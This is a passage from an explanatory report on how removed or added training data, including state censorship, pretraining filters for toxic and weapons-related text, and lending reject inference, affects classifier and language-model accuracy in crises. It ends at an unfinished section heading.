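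Researchers further trained copies of Llama 2 13b, an open language model, each on one of three sets of Chinese text: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or a random sample of the remaining web text. They then asked each version about Chinese politics and compared its answers with those of the original model. All three sets made the answers more favourable to the government, and scripted news had the strongest effect. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80% of the time when the questions were in Chinese. Because the second set matched the scripted news by topic and date, the events covered can't explain the stronger effect of scripted news.

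The study offers only indirect evidence of how far state text has influenced commercial models, whose training data are secret. Annotators compared answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing which language each question had been in. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, compared with about half the time for questions unrelated to China.

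Adding text can distort a classifier's probabilities as much as removing it. At the messaging service, filter C lowers the violation rate that developers see on the sensitive topic to 13%. If nobody removed any messages but a government added 3,600 harmless ones on the topic, 600 of the 4,600 messages would be violations, which is also 13%. A classifier whose only input is the topic would make the same mistake in both cases.

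Adding messages does less damage to a classifier that reads the full text, because all 600 violations are still there to learn from, including the few that contain a coded phrase. Added text is also easier to find than missing posts, because it is in the dataset. Waight and colleagues identified it by matching passages. Excluding official websites wouldn't be enough to remove it, though, since only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites.

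China's government both deletes posts and adds its own text, and each practice reduces the share of criticism in the training data. If someone restored the deleted posts but left the state's text in place, criticism would still be underrepresented.

### Whether poor information makes rulers less secure

The phrase "dictator's dilemma" comes from Ronald Wintrobe, who argued in 1998 that frightened subjects hide their discontent, so a more powerful dictator has more reason to feel insecure. Gehlbach and colleagues question this conclusion with a mathematical model in which repression makes public support less informative but also makes it easier for the ruler to mobilise the security forces against a possible challenge.

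Let *p* be the probability that the ruler is popular. If he is, the public always expresses support. If he isn't, it still does so with probability *q*, which rises with repression. By Bayes' rule,

P(popular | public support) = p / (p + (1 − p)q)

The ruler and the opposition both see the public's reaction, but neither knows whether the ruler is popular. The ruler first decides whether to mobilise, which guarantees his survival but loses him a share of the value of staying in power. The opposition then decides whether to challenge him, and a challenge succeeds only if he is unpopular and hasn't mobilised. In one example, the ruler has a 30% chance of being popular, and the opposition holds back only when it is at least 80% sure that he is.

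| | Mild repression | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that people feign support (*q*) | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Cost of mobilising | 90% | 60% | 20% |
| Chance that he is popular, given public support | 81% | 46% | 32% |
| What the ruler does after public support | nothing | nothing | mobilises |
| What the opposition does | holds back | challenges | holds back |
| Overall chance that he loses power | 0% | 35% | 0% |

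If the public openly opposes the ruler, he mobilises and survives at every level of repression. If the public appears to support him, he is in danger at the moderate level, where he gambles that the support is real and the opposition gambles that it isn't. A severely repressive ruler knows least about public opinion, so he spends money and effort mobilising even when there may be no threat, and this keeps him in power.

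If the model is right, a censorship classifier that fails in a crisis is most dangerous to a ruler who would use it to decide whether there is a threat, since one who mobilises regardless needs it less. In the model, rulers can also use partly competitive elections to learn about discontent and influence the opposition's beliefs. In the version published in 2026, Gehlbach and colleagues conclude that managing information this way can allow for more repression. Another of Farrell's commenters made the less formal objection that the Chinese Communist Party has held power since 1949 with reports from local officials and informants, and has never needed especially good data.

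Anastasopoulos and Lian give a separate reason to doubt that AI will make autocrats secure, most of which would apply even if the training data were uncensored. Any system that estimates risk needs a cut-off. A low cut-off flags many innocent people and provokes a backlash, while a high one misses real opponents. Because active dissidents are rare, false alarms also far outnumber correct ones. In their example, a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It would catch about ten of them and flag about 10,000 innocent people.

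They say no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic, but that is true only if the error rate stays fixed. A system that wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000 would produce about 100 false alarms, which a security service could easily check. Some of their examples also aren't prediction errors. In 2022, officials in Henan reportedly turned bank depositors' COVID health codes red to stop them travelling to a protest, which was a deliberate abuse of the system.

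The problem of rare events also becomes less severe in a crisis, which is when Yang expects a classifier's accuracy to suffer most. If one person in a hundred became a threat, about half of the people flagged by the 99% accurate system would be real threats, up from one in a thousand. The problem hardly applies to a censor sorting messages on a topic where most messages break the rules.

Under filter C, the messaging service's classifier gives each sensitive message a 13% chance of being a violation. If the operators noticed the crisis and lowered the cut-off from 50% to 10%, the classifier would flag all of these messages, and its accuracy would rise from 74.8% to 82.8%, as high as the reference model's. But for every 10,000 messages sent, it would also flag 1,600 harmless ones about a protest, which Anastasopoulos and Lian would expect to bring more people onto the streets.

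## Language models trained with sensitive text removed

Chinese censors lose examples as a side effect of repression, but companies that build language models often delete sensitive text on purpose. They may want a model that doesn't insult people or can't explain how to make a weapon. Filtering can achieve this but also make the model worse at recognizing the kind of text that was removed. This matters to any service that uses a language model to screen posts or questions.

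### Recognising, producing and knowing

Developers first *pretrain* a language model on an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. The model repeatedly predicts the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, and each error leads to a small adjustment of its *parameters*, the numbers that determine its predictions. Developers then fine-tune the model on smaller sets of examples so that it answers questions, follows instructions or assigns labels.

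In *document filtering*, developers score each document with a word list or a classifier before pretraining, and discard every document that scores above a cut-off. This may affect three of the model's abilities. *Recognising* sensitive material means labelling it correctly, as a moderator does. *Producing* it means writing it, for example by continuing a conversation with an insult. *Knowing* it means being able to supply the facts it contains, such as the properties of a particular virus.

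Recognizing something doesn't always require the ability to produce it. A customs officer, for example, can learn to spot forged passports without being able to print one. A classifier's accuracy depends on recognition, so an experiment that measures only production or knowledge gives indirect evidence about how well a filtered model would screen messages.

### Removing toxic text

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different selections of text. To find toxic documents, they used Perspective, a classifier that scores text from 0 to 1 for insults, threats, obscenity and attacks on people's identity. They tried five cut-off scores, a list of "bad words", and an inverse filter that discarded the least toxic documents.

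They then fine-tuned each model on labelled examples and tested how well it told toxic text from harmless text. Separately, they measured how much toxic text each model produced when prompted. The table gives their results for C4, a collection of web pages. The last two columns show average changes relative to the model trained on all of C4.

| Documents removed | Text kept | Recognising toxicity | Producing toxicity |
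|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (score below 0.06) | 92.2% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Score above 0.95 | 97.7% | −0.7% | 0 |
| Score above 0.9 | 94.9% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Score above 0.7 | 85.8% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Score above 0.5 | 75.8% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 60.8% | −5.2% | −52.1% |
| Any listed word | 78.6% | −1.8% | −25.6% |

Recognition and production both declined as the filter got stricter, but production declined far more. On the Pile, a more varied collection that includes books and scientific papers, the strictest cut-off lowered recognition by 2.7% and production by 31.1%.

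The recognition tests behind these averages gave very different results. On Toxigen, a set of statements about minority groups, the strictest C4 filter lowered the score only from 91.1 to 90.2. On the fourth round of DynaHate, whose examples are deliberately difficult, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6. At the messaging service, the removed region grows from 10% to 40% of messages in a crisis. If the DynaHate scores were accuracies, and the 8.6-point loss applied inside that region with no loss outside it, the accuracy formula would give a fall in the crisis 2.6 points larger than without the filter. Filter C made the fall 6 points larger, but its classifier, unlike Longpre and colleagues' models, had no unfiltered examples to learn from afterwards.

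The filtered models also had less text to learn from. Longpre and colleagues say this may explain why the models did worse at answering questions unrelated to toxicity, by 2.7% on average at the strictest cut-off. But it's a poor explanation for why they got worse at recognizing toxicity, because the inverse filter removed 7.8% of the text and improved recognition, while the 0.9 cut-off removed only 5.1% and made it worse.

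A filter for toxic text can also remove good writing. Books were the most toxic part of the Pile by Perspective's scores, but among the best written by a separate measure of quality. Leaving out all the books lowered recognition of toxicity by 1.3%, so the models had apparently learned something about abusive language from novels.

### Adding posts from 4chan

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added abusive text to the training data instead of removing it. They started with C4, which they treated as clean, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a great deal of abusive content. They raised the forum's share of the text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, keeping the amount of C4 the same. They trained a model with about a billion parameters twice on each mixture.

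To test recognition, Li and colleagues gave each model four worked examples and then asked it whether a Toxigen statement was toxic. The models got steadily better at this as the share of 4chan posts rose. The researchers also used *linear probes*, simple classifiers that take a model's internal signals as input rather than its answers. Probes on the model with 25% 4chan text were on average only about 0.7 to 1.2 points more accurate than probes on the C4-only model, but more of the 4chan-trained model's components reached high accuracy.

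Their explanation concerns how networks store what they learn. A network represents each feature of a text, such as its language or its tone, roughly as a direction in a space. There are usually more features than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. For a feature *i*, they define

entanglement = the largest value of |v_i · v_j| over all other features j

where *v_i* is a vector of length 1 in the feature's direction. The value is 0 if the feature is perpendicular to every other and 1 if it shares a line with one of them. In a toy network with 12 features and four dimensions, at least one feature must have an entanglement of 0.43 or more. When the researchers gave this network more examples of its rarest features, the entanglement of those features dropped sharply. If toxicity is rare in the training text, its direction may lie close to that of something harmless, such as slang,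 and a classifier that relies on it will confuse the two.

The 4chan posts also made the models' output more toxic. On a scale from 0 to 100, the toxicity of their continuations of Toxigen prompts rose from 41.4 with no 4chan text to 49.5 with 10%. However, toxicity was easier to reduce afterwards in the model trained with 10% 4chan text. Slightly shifting the models' internal signals away from toxicity as they wrote lowered the score to 36.3 for the clean model and 16.3 for the 10% model. Training on pairs of better and worse answers lowered the scores to 38.9 and 27.5. Ordinary fine-tuning left the two models with similar scores, 39.3 and 37.6.

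Li et al. and Longpre et al. agree that models recognise toxicity better when they have seen more of it. The size of the effect seems to depend on later fine-tuning. Removing toxic text hardly affected the Toxigen score of models that were then fine-tuned on labelled examples, so fine-tuning may make up for much of the loss on easier material. Some of the gain from adding 4chan text could also have come from the larger amount of training data, since the mixtures ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens.

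### Removing dangerous knowledge

Developers who filter training data because they worry about weapons want the model to lack certain facts, and they usually count a lower score as a success. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed biology text that serves as a harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. Their strict filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a list, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. A milder version used a classifier to check the flagged documents from the final stage and restored those it classified as harmless. The unfiltered model is a fair reference model because every model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, with the filtered models repeating some text to reach that total.

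A program that always picked the longest answer would have scored 46% on their original multiple-choice test, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining questions, where guessing gives 25%, strict filtering lowered the score from 43.0% to 35.4%. On a harder version, which prevents the model from comparing the options, filtering lowered the score from 36.3% to 24.4%, which is no measurable improvement over guessing.

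*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar filter at Anthropic, which removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model trained on the filtered data scored 30.8% on questions about such weapons, compared with 33.7% for a model trained on unfiltered data. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's accuracy above chance. Both models trained on the same number of documents, because the researchers drew the filtered set from a larger pool.

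Chen and colleagues lacked labelled documents, so they had language models write harmful and harmless ones and tested several classifiers on these. A large model with written instructions scored highest, with an F1 of 0.96, ahead of a small fine-tuned model with 0.94. But when they used the large model as a second check on real pretraining documents, the resulting filter slightly raised the score on weapons questions, which it was meant to lower. They suspect that the real documents differed too much from the artificial ones for the test to identify the best filter.

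Filtering whole documents may be too coarse. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English web pages, learned basic French from short quotations in those pages. A document filter must either leave such passages in or throw out the harmless text around them. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. The milder version left the medical tokens in the text but did not train the model to predict them. The stricter version also hid them from the model by replacing them with a placeholder.

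They measured the effect by how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. To match their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model would need about a thirtieth of the computing after document filtering and less than a 7,000th after token removal. The filtered models could still write about medicine, but what they wrote was usually wrong. One sentence described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

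In the most recent example, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of a model that it planned to let anyone download. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The failure rate doubled, but the released model still did far better than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which solved 33.3%. Removing the material probably had so little effect because exploiting a flaw takes a lot of general programming skill, which Moonshot had been improving.

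The cut may not have affected pretraining. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, its base still contained whatever K3 had learned about cyberattacks in pretraining.

| | Removed material | Score inside the domain | Score outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, strict filter | Biology related to weapons | 43.0% → 35.4% | 56.1% → 55.5%, average of four tests |
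| Chen and colleagues | Weapons of mass destruction | 33.7% → 30.8% | No significant drop |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | Near chance on two medical exams | No noticeable drop, except slightly in biology |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Cyberattacks | 90.5% → 81% | No comparison in Constantin's article |

Losses outside the removed domain were small or absent. O'Brien and colleagues' milder filter raised the average on general tests to 57.9%, so a change of half a percentage point in either direction probably means little. A developer who looked only at general tests would see almost no sign that anything was missing.

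Toxicity and weapons knowledge seem to respond differently to filtering. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that precise facts appear in a small number of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts. A tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on precise knowledge, and a model can pick it up from all sorts of text. This hypothesis fits the results so far.

### When missing knowledge becomes a fault

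A language model trained without text about weapons is better suited to answering the public's questions, but less suited to screening those questions for attempts to build a weapon or checking suspicious code for an attack. In ordinary times, a model used for screening may get few difficult cases. During an epidemic, questions about viruses could become common, and the model would have to distinguish the occasional dangerous person from a great many worried ones.

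The two weapons filters and Moonshot's cut give only indirect evidence of how well filtered models recognize dangerous text, because the reported tests cover facts and skills. A model that can't answer a question about a virus might still classify the question as dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models had lost facts but could still answer biology questions well when given a passage containing the answer. A filtered classifier given a good written description of what to look for might therefore do better than its own knowledge would suggest.

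Like the two studies of toxicity, Rathi and Radford tested recognition directly, but got much more encouraging results. They trained linear probes to tell medical tokens from other tokens. Probes on the filtered models were only slightly less accurate than probes on the unfiltered one, and the difference shrank as the models got larger.

They also fine-tuned the models to refuse health questions and answer everything else, which is close to what a screener does. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The milder token filter led to slightly fewer correct refusals than no filter. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. The improvement from token removal therefore doesn't carry over to the milder filter or to filters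 that discard whole documents.

A model trained without medical text can be very good at refusing medical questions. Rathi and Radford think this is because it only has to detect unfamiliar words. Toxic text is harder to detect, because a model trained on filtered text has seen most of the same words in harmless sentences. The messaging service's filters differ in a similar way. Filter A removes the whole sensitive topic, so a message about it is unfamiliar to the classifier. Filter C leaves in the harmless messages about the topic, so the classifier learns that messages about it are usually harmless.

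Unfamiliarity is a crude signal, however. When Rathi and Radford used probes to tell neurology text from infectious disease text, the filtered models did poorly, although they could recognise medical text in general. Recognising medical text is enough for a model that should refuse the whole subject, but a moderator usually needs to distinguish between topics within it.

At the messaging service, a model that recognised only the topic could flag every sensitive message and reach 82.8% accuracy in the crisis. If it could also tell violations from harmless messages on that topic 90% of the time, it would reach 94.8%. The extra 12 points come entirely from distinguishing between messages of the kind removed from training. A crisis could also weaken the signal, because harmless messages would also be full of new names and events that the model had never seen.

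### Large models that do better with no filter

Mohri and colleagues conclude that, with enough computing power, "the best data filter is no data filter", which appears to contradict the case for filtering. They compared training on whole random samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with training on five filtered versions of each sample. The lightest filter kept about half the text and the strictest kept 2.1%. The models ranged from 15 million to 7 billion parameters and could train on the same text many times.

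Models with at least 330 million parameters, trained on a sample of 670 million tokens, eventually did best when the text was left unfiltered. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, seemed unlikely ever to do better without filtering than with most of the filters. With larger samples, it took much more computing before unfiltered text gave the best results. By extrapolation, training on the archive's full 240 trillion tokens would start to work better without filtering at around 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times the researchers' estimate for the largest training runs.

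A simplified model shows why size matters. Suppose a network must learn several unrelated tasks, some useful and some junk, and has room for only *r* independent patterns. Its lowest possible error is then

error = noise + σ²_{r+1} + σ²_{r+2} + …

where the σ's measure the importance of each pattern the tasks require, from largest to smallest. A small network has to leave some patterns out, and junk competes with useful material for space. Once *r* is large enough, the extra terms vanish and the junk does no harm. Li and colleagues' account of entanglement also depends on a shortage of space, so a larger model might separate toxicity from slang more easily. But extra room can't supply examples that somebody removed.

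None of the five filters was designed to remove a sensitive topic, so these results don't show whether removing one would harm a model. The filters selected pages by features such as language, repetition, the presence of common English words and resemblance to good writing. The main measure was also each model's average error in predicting the next token across three broad collections of text. Suppose a topic accounts for one token in a thousand. If the error on that topic doubled from 3.37 to 6.74, the average would rise only from 3.37 to 3.373, a change too small to notice.

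An average can hide a local weakness, as one of Mohri and colleagues' experiments shows. They added web pages with the words in random order to the training text. A model with 330 million parameters then predicted normal text better on average, presumably because the scrambled pages still showed which words occur together. The advantage disappeared on the first token of a document, because the model can't tell there whether the page is scrambled.

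The study does weaken one argument for filtering, that unpleasant or low-quality text makes a model worse at everything else. Li and colleagues' results also weaken it. With the amount of training held equal, scores on a broad exam rose from 31.2% with no 4chan text to 32.8% with 20%, then fell to 31.4% with 25%. A developer of a large model who wants to remove sensitive text therefore needs a more specific reason, such as keeping weapons knowledge from the public.

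Mohri and colleagues' optimism also depends on false statements being rare in the unfiltered text. They checked this by searching the archive for pages related to exam questions. For astronomy, they found an average of 2.03 pages per question that supported the correct answer and 0.14 that contradicted it. The ratio could be much worse for political questions in a censored language, where critics' pages are missing and the government has added its own text.

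## Lending, medicine and disaster messages

Researchers can blame a filter for a classifier's failure in a crisis only if they show that the same classifier would have done better had its training data included the items the filter removed. They can sometimes show this in lending, where every rejected application leaves a gap in the data. In hospitals and disaster response, classifiers have often failed for other reasons, and complete data from before the crisis would have helped little.

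### Loans that nobody made

Lenders have their own methods for addressing the selective labels problem, called *reject inference*. These methods estimate whether rejected applicants would have repaid, so that a model can train on both rejected and accepted applicants.

The crudest approach is to assume that every rejected applicant would have defaulted. In *hard cut-off augmentation*, analysts train a model on accepted applicants, apply it to the rejected ones and label those above a threshold of predicted risk as bad. In *parcelling*, they sort the rejected applicants into bands of predicted risk and label a share of each band as bad. If 20% of the accepted applicants in a band defaulted, an analyst might label 30% of the rejected ones as bad, assuming the lender had reasons to reject them. The analyst can't use the lender's records to check whether 30% is right.

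Most studies of reject inference test it on accepted applicants, which repeats the sampling bias it is meant to correct. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, could test it better because the online lender Monedo had approved 1,967 applicants in Spain without scoring them. Of these, 66% fell at least three months behind on their payments, compared with 39% of the 39,579 applicants Monedo had scored and accepted. Monedo usually accepted 20% to 40% of applicants, so roughly 73% to 84% of those it rejected would have fallen that far behind.

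When the researchers estimated a model's AUC from accepted applicants alone, the estimate was typically off by 0.12, for models whose real AUC was about 0.80. That figure doesn't show whether the estimates were too high or too low, but in their simulated loan market, where they knew everybody's outcome, testing on accepted applicants made the model look better than it was. The test suggested that 1.4% of the loans the model approved would go bad, but among new applicants the figure was 21%.

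The simulation also comes close to measuring the filter's effect on training. A model trained on everyone's true outcomes approved about 6 percentage points fewer bad loans than one trained on accepted applicants. Some of that difference may come from the first model's larger training set.

Reject inference recovered little of the loss. These are some of the results on Monedo's randomly approved applicants:

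| Treatment of rejected applicants | AUC | Bad loans among those the model would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Label them all bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Hard cut-off augmentation | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Give more weight to accepted applicants who resemble the whole population | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Kozodoi and colleagues' method | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Their method first sets aside the rejected applicants who least resemble accepted ones. A simple model then labels only the cases it is most confident about, and a more powerful model trains on the enlarged data. Setting applicants aside improved the measures that matter to a lender more than any other step they added to a standard method. This makes sense because a model trained on accepted applicants has little basis for making predictions about people unlike them.

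Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that lenders have more to gain from better evaluation than from better training. They assigned each rejected applicant a random outcome based on an existing model's risk estimate, calculated the AUC on all applicants, and averaged the results over many repetitions. This reduced the typical error in the AUC estimate from 0.12 to 0.01. The method worked even though the assigned outcomes were often wrong for individuals, because they only have to be about right on average.

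None of this evidence comes from a crisis, so it can't be used to measure a robustness gap. It does show that the removed region in lending is large and much riskier than the rest. If a lender relaxed its standards, or if safer customers stopped borrowing in a recession, its old test results would be a poor guide to its losses.

### Similar scores from different causes

In the lending simulation by Chien and colleagues, the model rejects everyone in one group, so it never receives data showing that many of them would have repaid. The researchers produced this result in several ways, and for each they compared the AUC the lender would calculate from its collected outcomes with the true AUC on an unbiased sample.

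| What went wrong at the start | Observed AUC | True AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.756 to 0.795 | 0.756 |
| The training data had no repaid loans from the group | 0.811 | 0.660 |
| The lender changed its approval cut-off once | 0.790 | 0.638 |
| One input had much lower values for the group in the training data | 0.787 | 0.614 |

The largest gap, between 0.787 and 0.614, arose when the initial data included everyone in the group but one of their inputs was on average five standard deviations lower than it would be later. The model therefore learned the wrong relationship between that input and repayment. Removing the group's repaid loans caused a smaller gap, between 0.811 and 0.660. In both cases the lender would have seen a slightly better score than if nothing had gone wrong.

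The change of cut-off matters because a crisis can cause it. A lender that becomes stricter in a recession may stop lending to a whole group. It then collects no loan outcomes from that group with which to judge when to start again, so the filter created by the recession may outlast it.

### Mortgage models before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, American lenders increasingly sold their mortgages to investors, who saw a borrower's credit score and a few other facts but nothing the loan officer had learned in person. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, studied subprime mortgages issued between 1997 and 2006. As lenders sold more of their loans, they had less reason to act on information that investors couldn't see. Later borrowers were riskier than earlier ones who looked the same on paper, and a model fitted to the earlier loans predicted too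 few defaults among the later ones.

Suppose 1,000 applicants have identical paperwork and 100 of them would default. A loan officer interviews them all and turns down 200, including 70 who would have defaulted. Of the 800 loans made, 30 (3.75%) go bad. If the officer stops interviewing and approves everyone, 10% go bad, but a model trained on the earlier loans still predicts 3.75%.

The same credit score now goes with a higher risk because a filter stopped working, though to an investor the change looks like concept shift. The interviews had kept out people who were worse risks than their paperwork suggested, which is a form of label-dependent removal. Those people came back when the interviews lost their purpose. Outcomes for the 200 rejected applicants would have revealed the problem in advance.

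Reject inference based on the paperwork would have missed any difference in risk between accepted and rejected applicants, because it would have given both groups the same 3.75% risk. Monedo's case was easier because its approvals were fully automated, so its reasons for rejecting people were probably in the data.

Falling house prices also caused many defaults that had nothing to do with a filter. But the price falls don't obviously explain why the model's forecasts of default were too low particularly for the borrowers a loan officer could have learned most about in person.

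### Hospitals during COVID-19

The US Veterans Health Administration uses a model to score more than five million patients for their risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. Its developers trained the model on records from 2016. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied it to 7.2 million veterans over five years. They took each patient's score in December, flagged the riskiest tenth and checked which patients had been admitted or had died by March.

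| Year of score | Patients admitted or dead within 90 days | Precision among flagged patients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.8% | 18.3% | 89.9% |
| 2017 | 3.9% | 18.7% | 89.9% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 89.8% |
| 2019 | 3.1% | 15.7% | 90.0% |
| 2020 | 3.0% | 14.3% | 89.9% |

Accuracy hardly changed, because about 97% of patients neither died nor went to hospital and the model was right about most of them. Precision fell by 4 percentage points, which meant about 18,000 more false alarms.

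The lower base rate accounts for most of that fall. In 2016, the model flagged 48% of the patients who were later admitted or died and 8.5% of the others. If those two rates had stayed the same, a base rate of 3.0% would have reduced precision to 14.9%. Kolla and colleagues also found large changes in the model's inputs, as veterans made fewer office visits and had different patterns of laboratory tests. But when they retrained the model without the inputs that had changed most, its performance declined just as much, which fits the base-rate explanation.

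Filtering had little to do with this, because the admissions were missing from the new data, not the old. If veterans avoided hospitals or hospitals had no room for them, a patient with the same illness became less likely to be admitted, which is a change in the label. But the timing is hard to explain by the pandemic alone. The first big drop is in the scores from December 2019, and most of the 90 days that followed came before the first American lockdowns.

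Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, trained 269 models on 102,666 cases at a German university hospital to predict which patients would die there after an operation. They tested the models on 4,802 patients from January to March 2020 and 2,251 from April and May, during the first wave of COVID-19. The average AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.87, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision across all cut-offs, fell from 0.22 to 0.07. The base rate can't explain the decline, because about 1% of patients died in each period.

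Kagerbauer and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to both a different mix of patients and a change in how the inputs relate to death. As evidence of the second, they note that the best models before and during the first wave relied on different inputs. The best neural network before the wave relied mainly on codes for the type of operation, while the best one during it relied more on laboratory values and requests for specialist advice. A related study, *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, reports fewer planned operations, sicker patients and a shift towards departments that do more urgent work, such as neurosurgery. Most of these changes had nearly disappeared after the second wave.

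The size of the decline is uncertain, because only 22 patients died in the second test period. All 269 models were tested on the same 22 deaths, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems. Training on only the last six months of 2019 didn't prevent the decline, which is consistent with a sudden change.

A model can also produce more alerts without any evidence that it has become less accurate. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the alerts from a widely used model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% in the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case to 21% in the third week after it. The University of Michigan switched off the alerts after nurses complained about how many there were.

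Part of the increase came from a fall in the number of patients, from 10,159 to 6,634, as hospitals cancelled planned surgery. If daily alerts had stayed at 953, the share would still have risen to 14%. But they rose to 1,363, which a fall in patient numbers can't explain, so the remaining patients must have been sicker or otherwise different. Wong and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, and many of the extra alerts may have been correct.

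Some of those patients had COVID-19, a disease that no earlier hospital record could contain. Filter A causes the same failure of overlap at the messaging service by removing every sensitive message, but in the hospital data nobody could have restored the missing examples. A reference model trained on complete records from 2019 would have lacked them too, so the loss due to filtering would be zero however badly the classifier did.

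A pandemic may change a hospital's data only briefly, and ordinary decisions can change them too. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They detected a shift in April 2020, during the first lockdown, but none over the pandemic as a whole. They also found shifts in earlier years, when one hospital changed how often it ordered two common blood tests. After those changes, their model's AUC for predicting deaths fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease.

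### Tweets about disasters

Relief agencies can use classifiers to find tweets that report injuries, damage or requests for help. Studies of these classifiers usually report F1, which is calculated from precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 excludes harmless items that a classifier correctly leaves alone, so it can move differently from accuracy. At the messaging service, the reference model's F1 rose from 0.67 to 0.74 in the crisis while its accuracy fell from 94.2% to 82.8%. For the veterans' risk score, F1 fell by 4.6 points while accuracy stayed the same. Readers therefore can't treat a loss of F1 points as a loss of accuracy.

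In the experiment by Pramanick and colleagues, a model trained only on earlier tweets scored 6.5 F1 points lower on Hurricane Sandy than one also trained on later tweets. The average difference was 4.4 points in a collection covering 26 crises and 4.1 points in another covering 19. Words changed meaning within days. "Irene", for instance, could refer to an earlier hurricane instead of a person, and people coined terms like "pre-sandy".

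The researchers removed nothing from the earlier tweets, so these differences indicate how much worse a classifier can get just because time has passed. The Sandy tweets came from an earlier project that had identified people affected by the storm and downloaded their tweets from before, during and after it. The other two collections came from keyword searches, which miss tweets that use new words, and this may be why the differences there were smaller. But those collections also had more categories and far fewer tweets per event, so the comparison doesn't show whether the keyword searches were the cause.

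Political upheaval may cause a bigger loss. Alim and colleagues trained several models on comments from the earlier part of the 2024 uprising in Bangladesh. The models' F1 scores, averaged over the categories, were 19 to 28 points lower on later comments than on a random test set. By then the government had fallen, and people were writing about different politicians and worries. Some of that loss may be due to smaller training sets, a problem Pramanick and colleagues avoided by keeping theirs the same size.

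Newer language models still classify some kinds of disaster message poorly. In *Edge-Deployable LLMs for Classification and Value-of-Information Ranking of Disaster-Related Tweets* (2026), Qwen3, a Chinese open-weight model, scored best of the models compared in all but one category. Its F1 was 0.894 for tweets about injured or dead people but only 0.394 for requests and urgent needs, the category where a missed message could lead to a death. These scores don't show how well the model would classify messages from a new disaster. Measuring that requires testing on events that happened after the training data ended. *Generalizing to Unseen Disaster Events* (2025) takes this kind of approach, dividing whole disasters by date so that no event appears in both the training and test data.

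### Sorting the failures by cause

The most useful way to sort these cases is to ask whether complete data from before the crisis would have prevented the failure.

| Case | Main cause | Would complete older data have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Monedo's loans | Removed items | Yes, with outcomes for rejected applicants |
| Simulated lender with no repaid loans from one group | Removed items | Yes |
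| Simulated lender with one input shifted | Changed meaning of an input | No, the lender would need consistent measurements |
| Subprime mortgages | Changed meaning of inputs, after lenders stopped screening | Partly, with outcomes for rejected applicants |
| Veterans' risk score | Fewer admissions and deaths | No |
| Surgery in Germany | Different mix of patients, and probably changed meaning of inputs | Probably not much |
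| Sepsis alerts | Sicker patients and a new disease | Not for the new disease |
| Tweets and comments in a crisis | New subjects and changed meaning of words | No |

Removed items are the main cause of the lost accuracy only in lending. That may partly reflect which studies exist, because a hospital or relief agency whose records are missing a kind of case has nothing to compare those records with. Kozodoi and colleagues had an unfiltered test set, but their data didn't cover a crisis. The hospital and Twitter researchers did have data from a crisis but didn't vary the filter. Measuring the loss due to filtering in any of these fields would require both an unfiltered test set and data from a crisis. A lender could get both by approving a small random sample of applicants every year and keeping the results until the next recession.

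## Estimating the gap without crisis labels and finding its causes

When a crisis begins, evaluators rarely have the labelled crisis data they need to measure a robustness gap. The messaging service would have a labelled test set that had gone through the filter and, within hours, thousands of new unlabelled messages. Its evaluators can use both to estimate crisis accuracy well, but they need to know what the filter did, or the estimate can be very inaccurate.

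### Weighting past errors by the new mix

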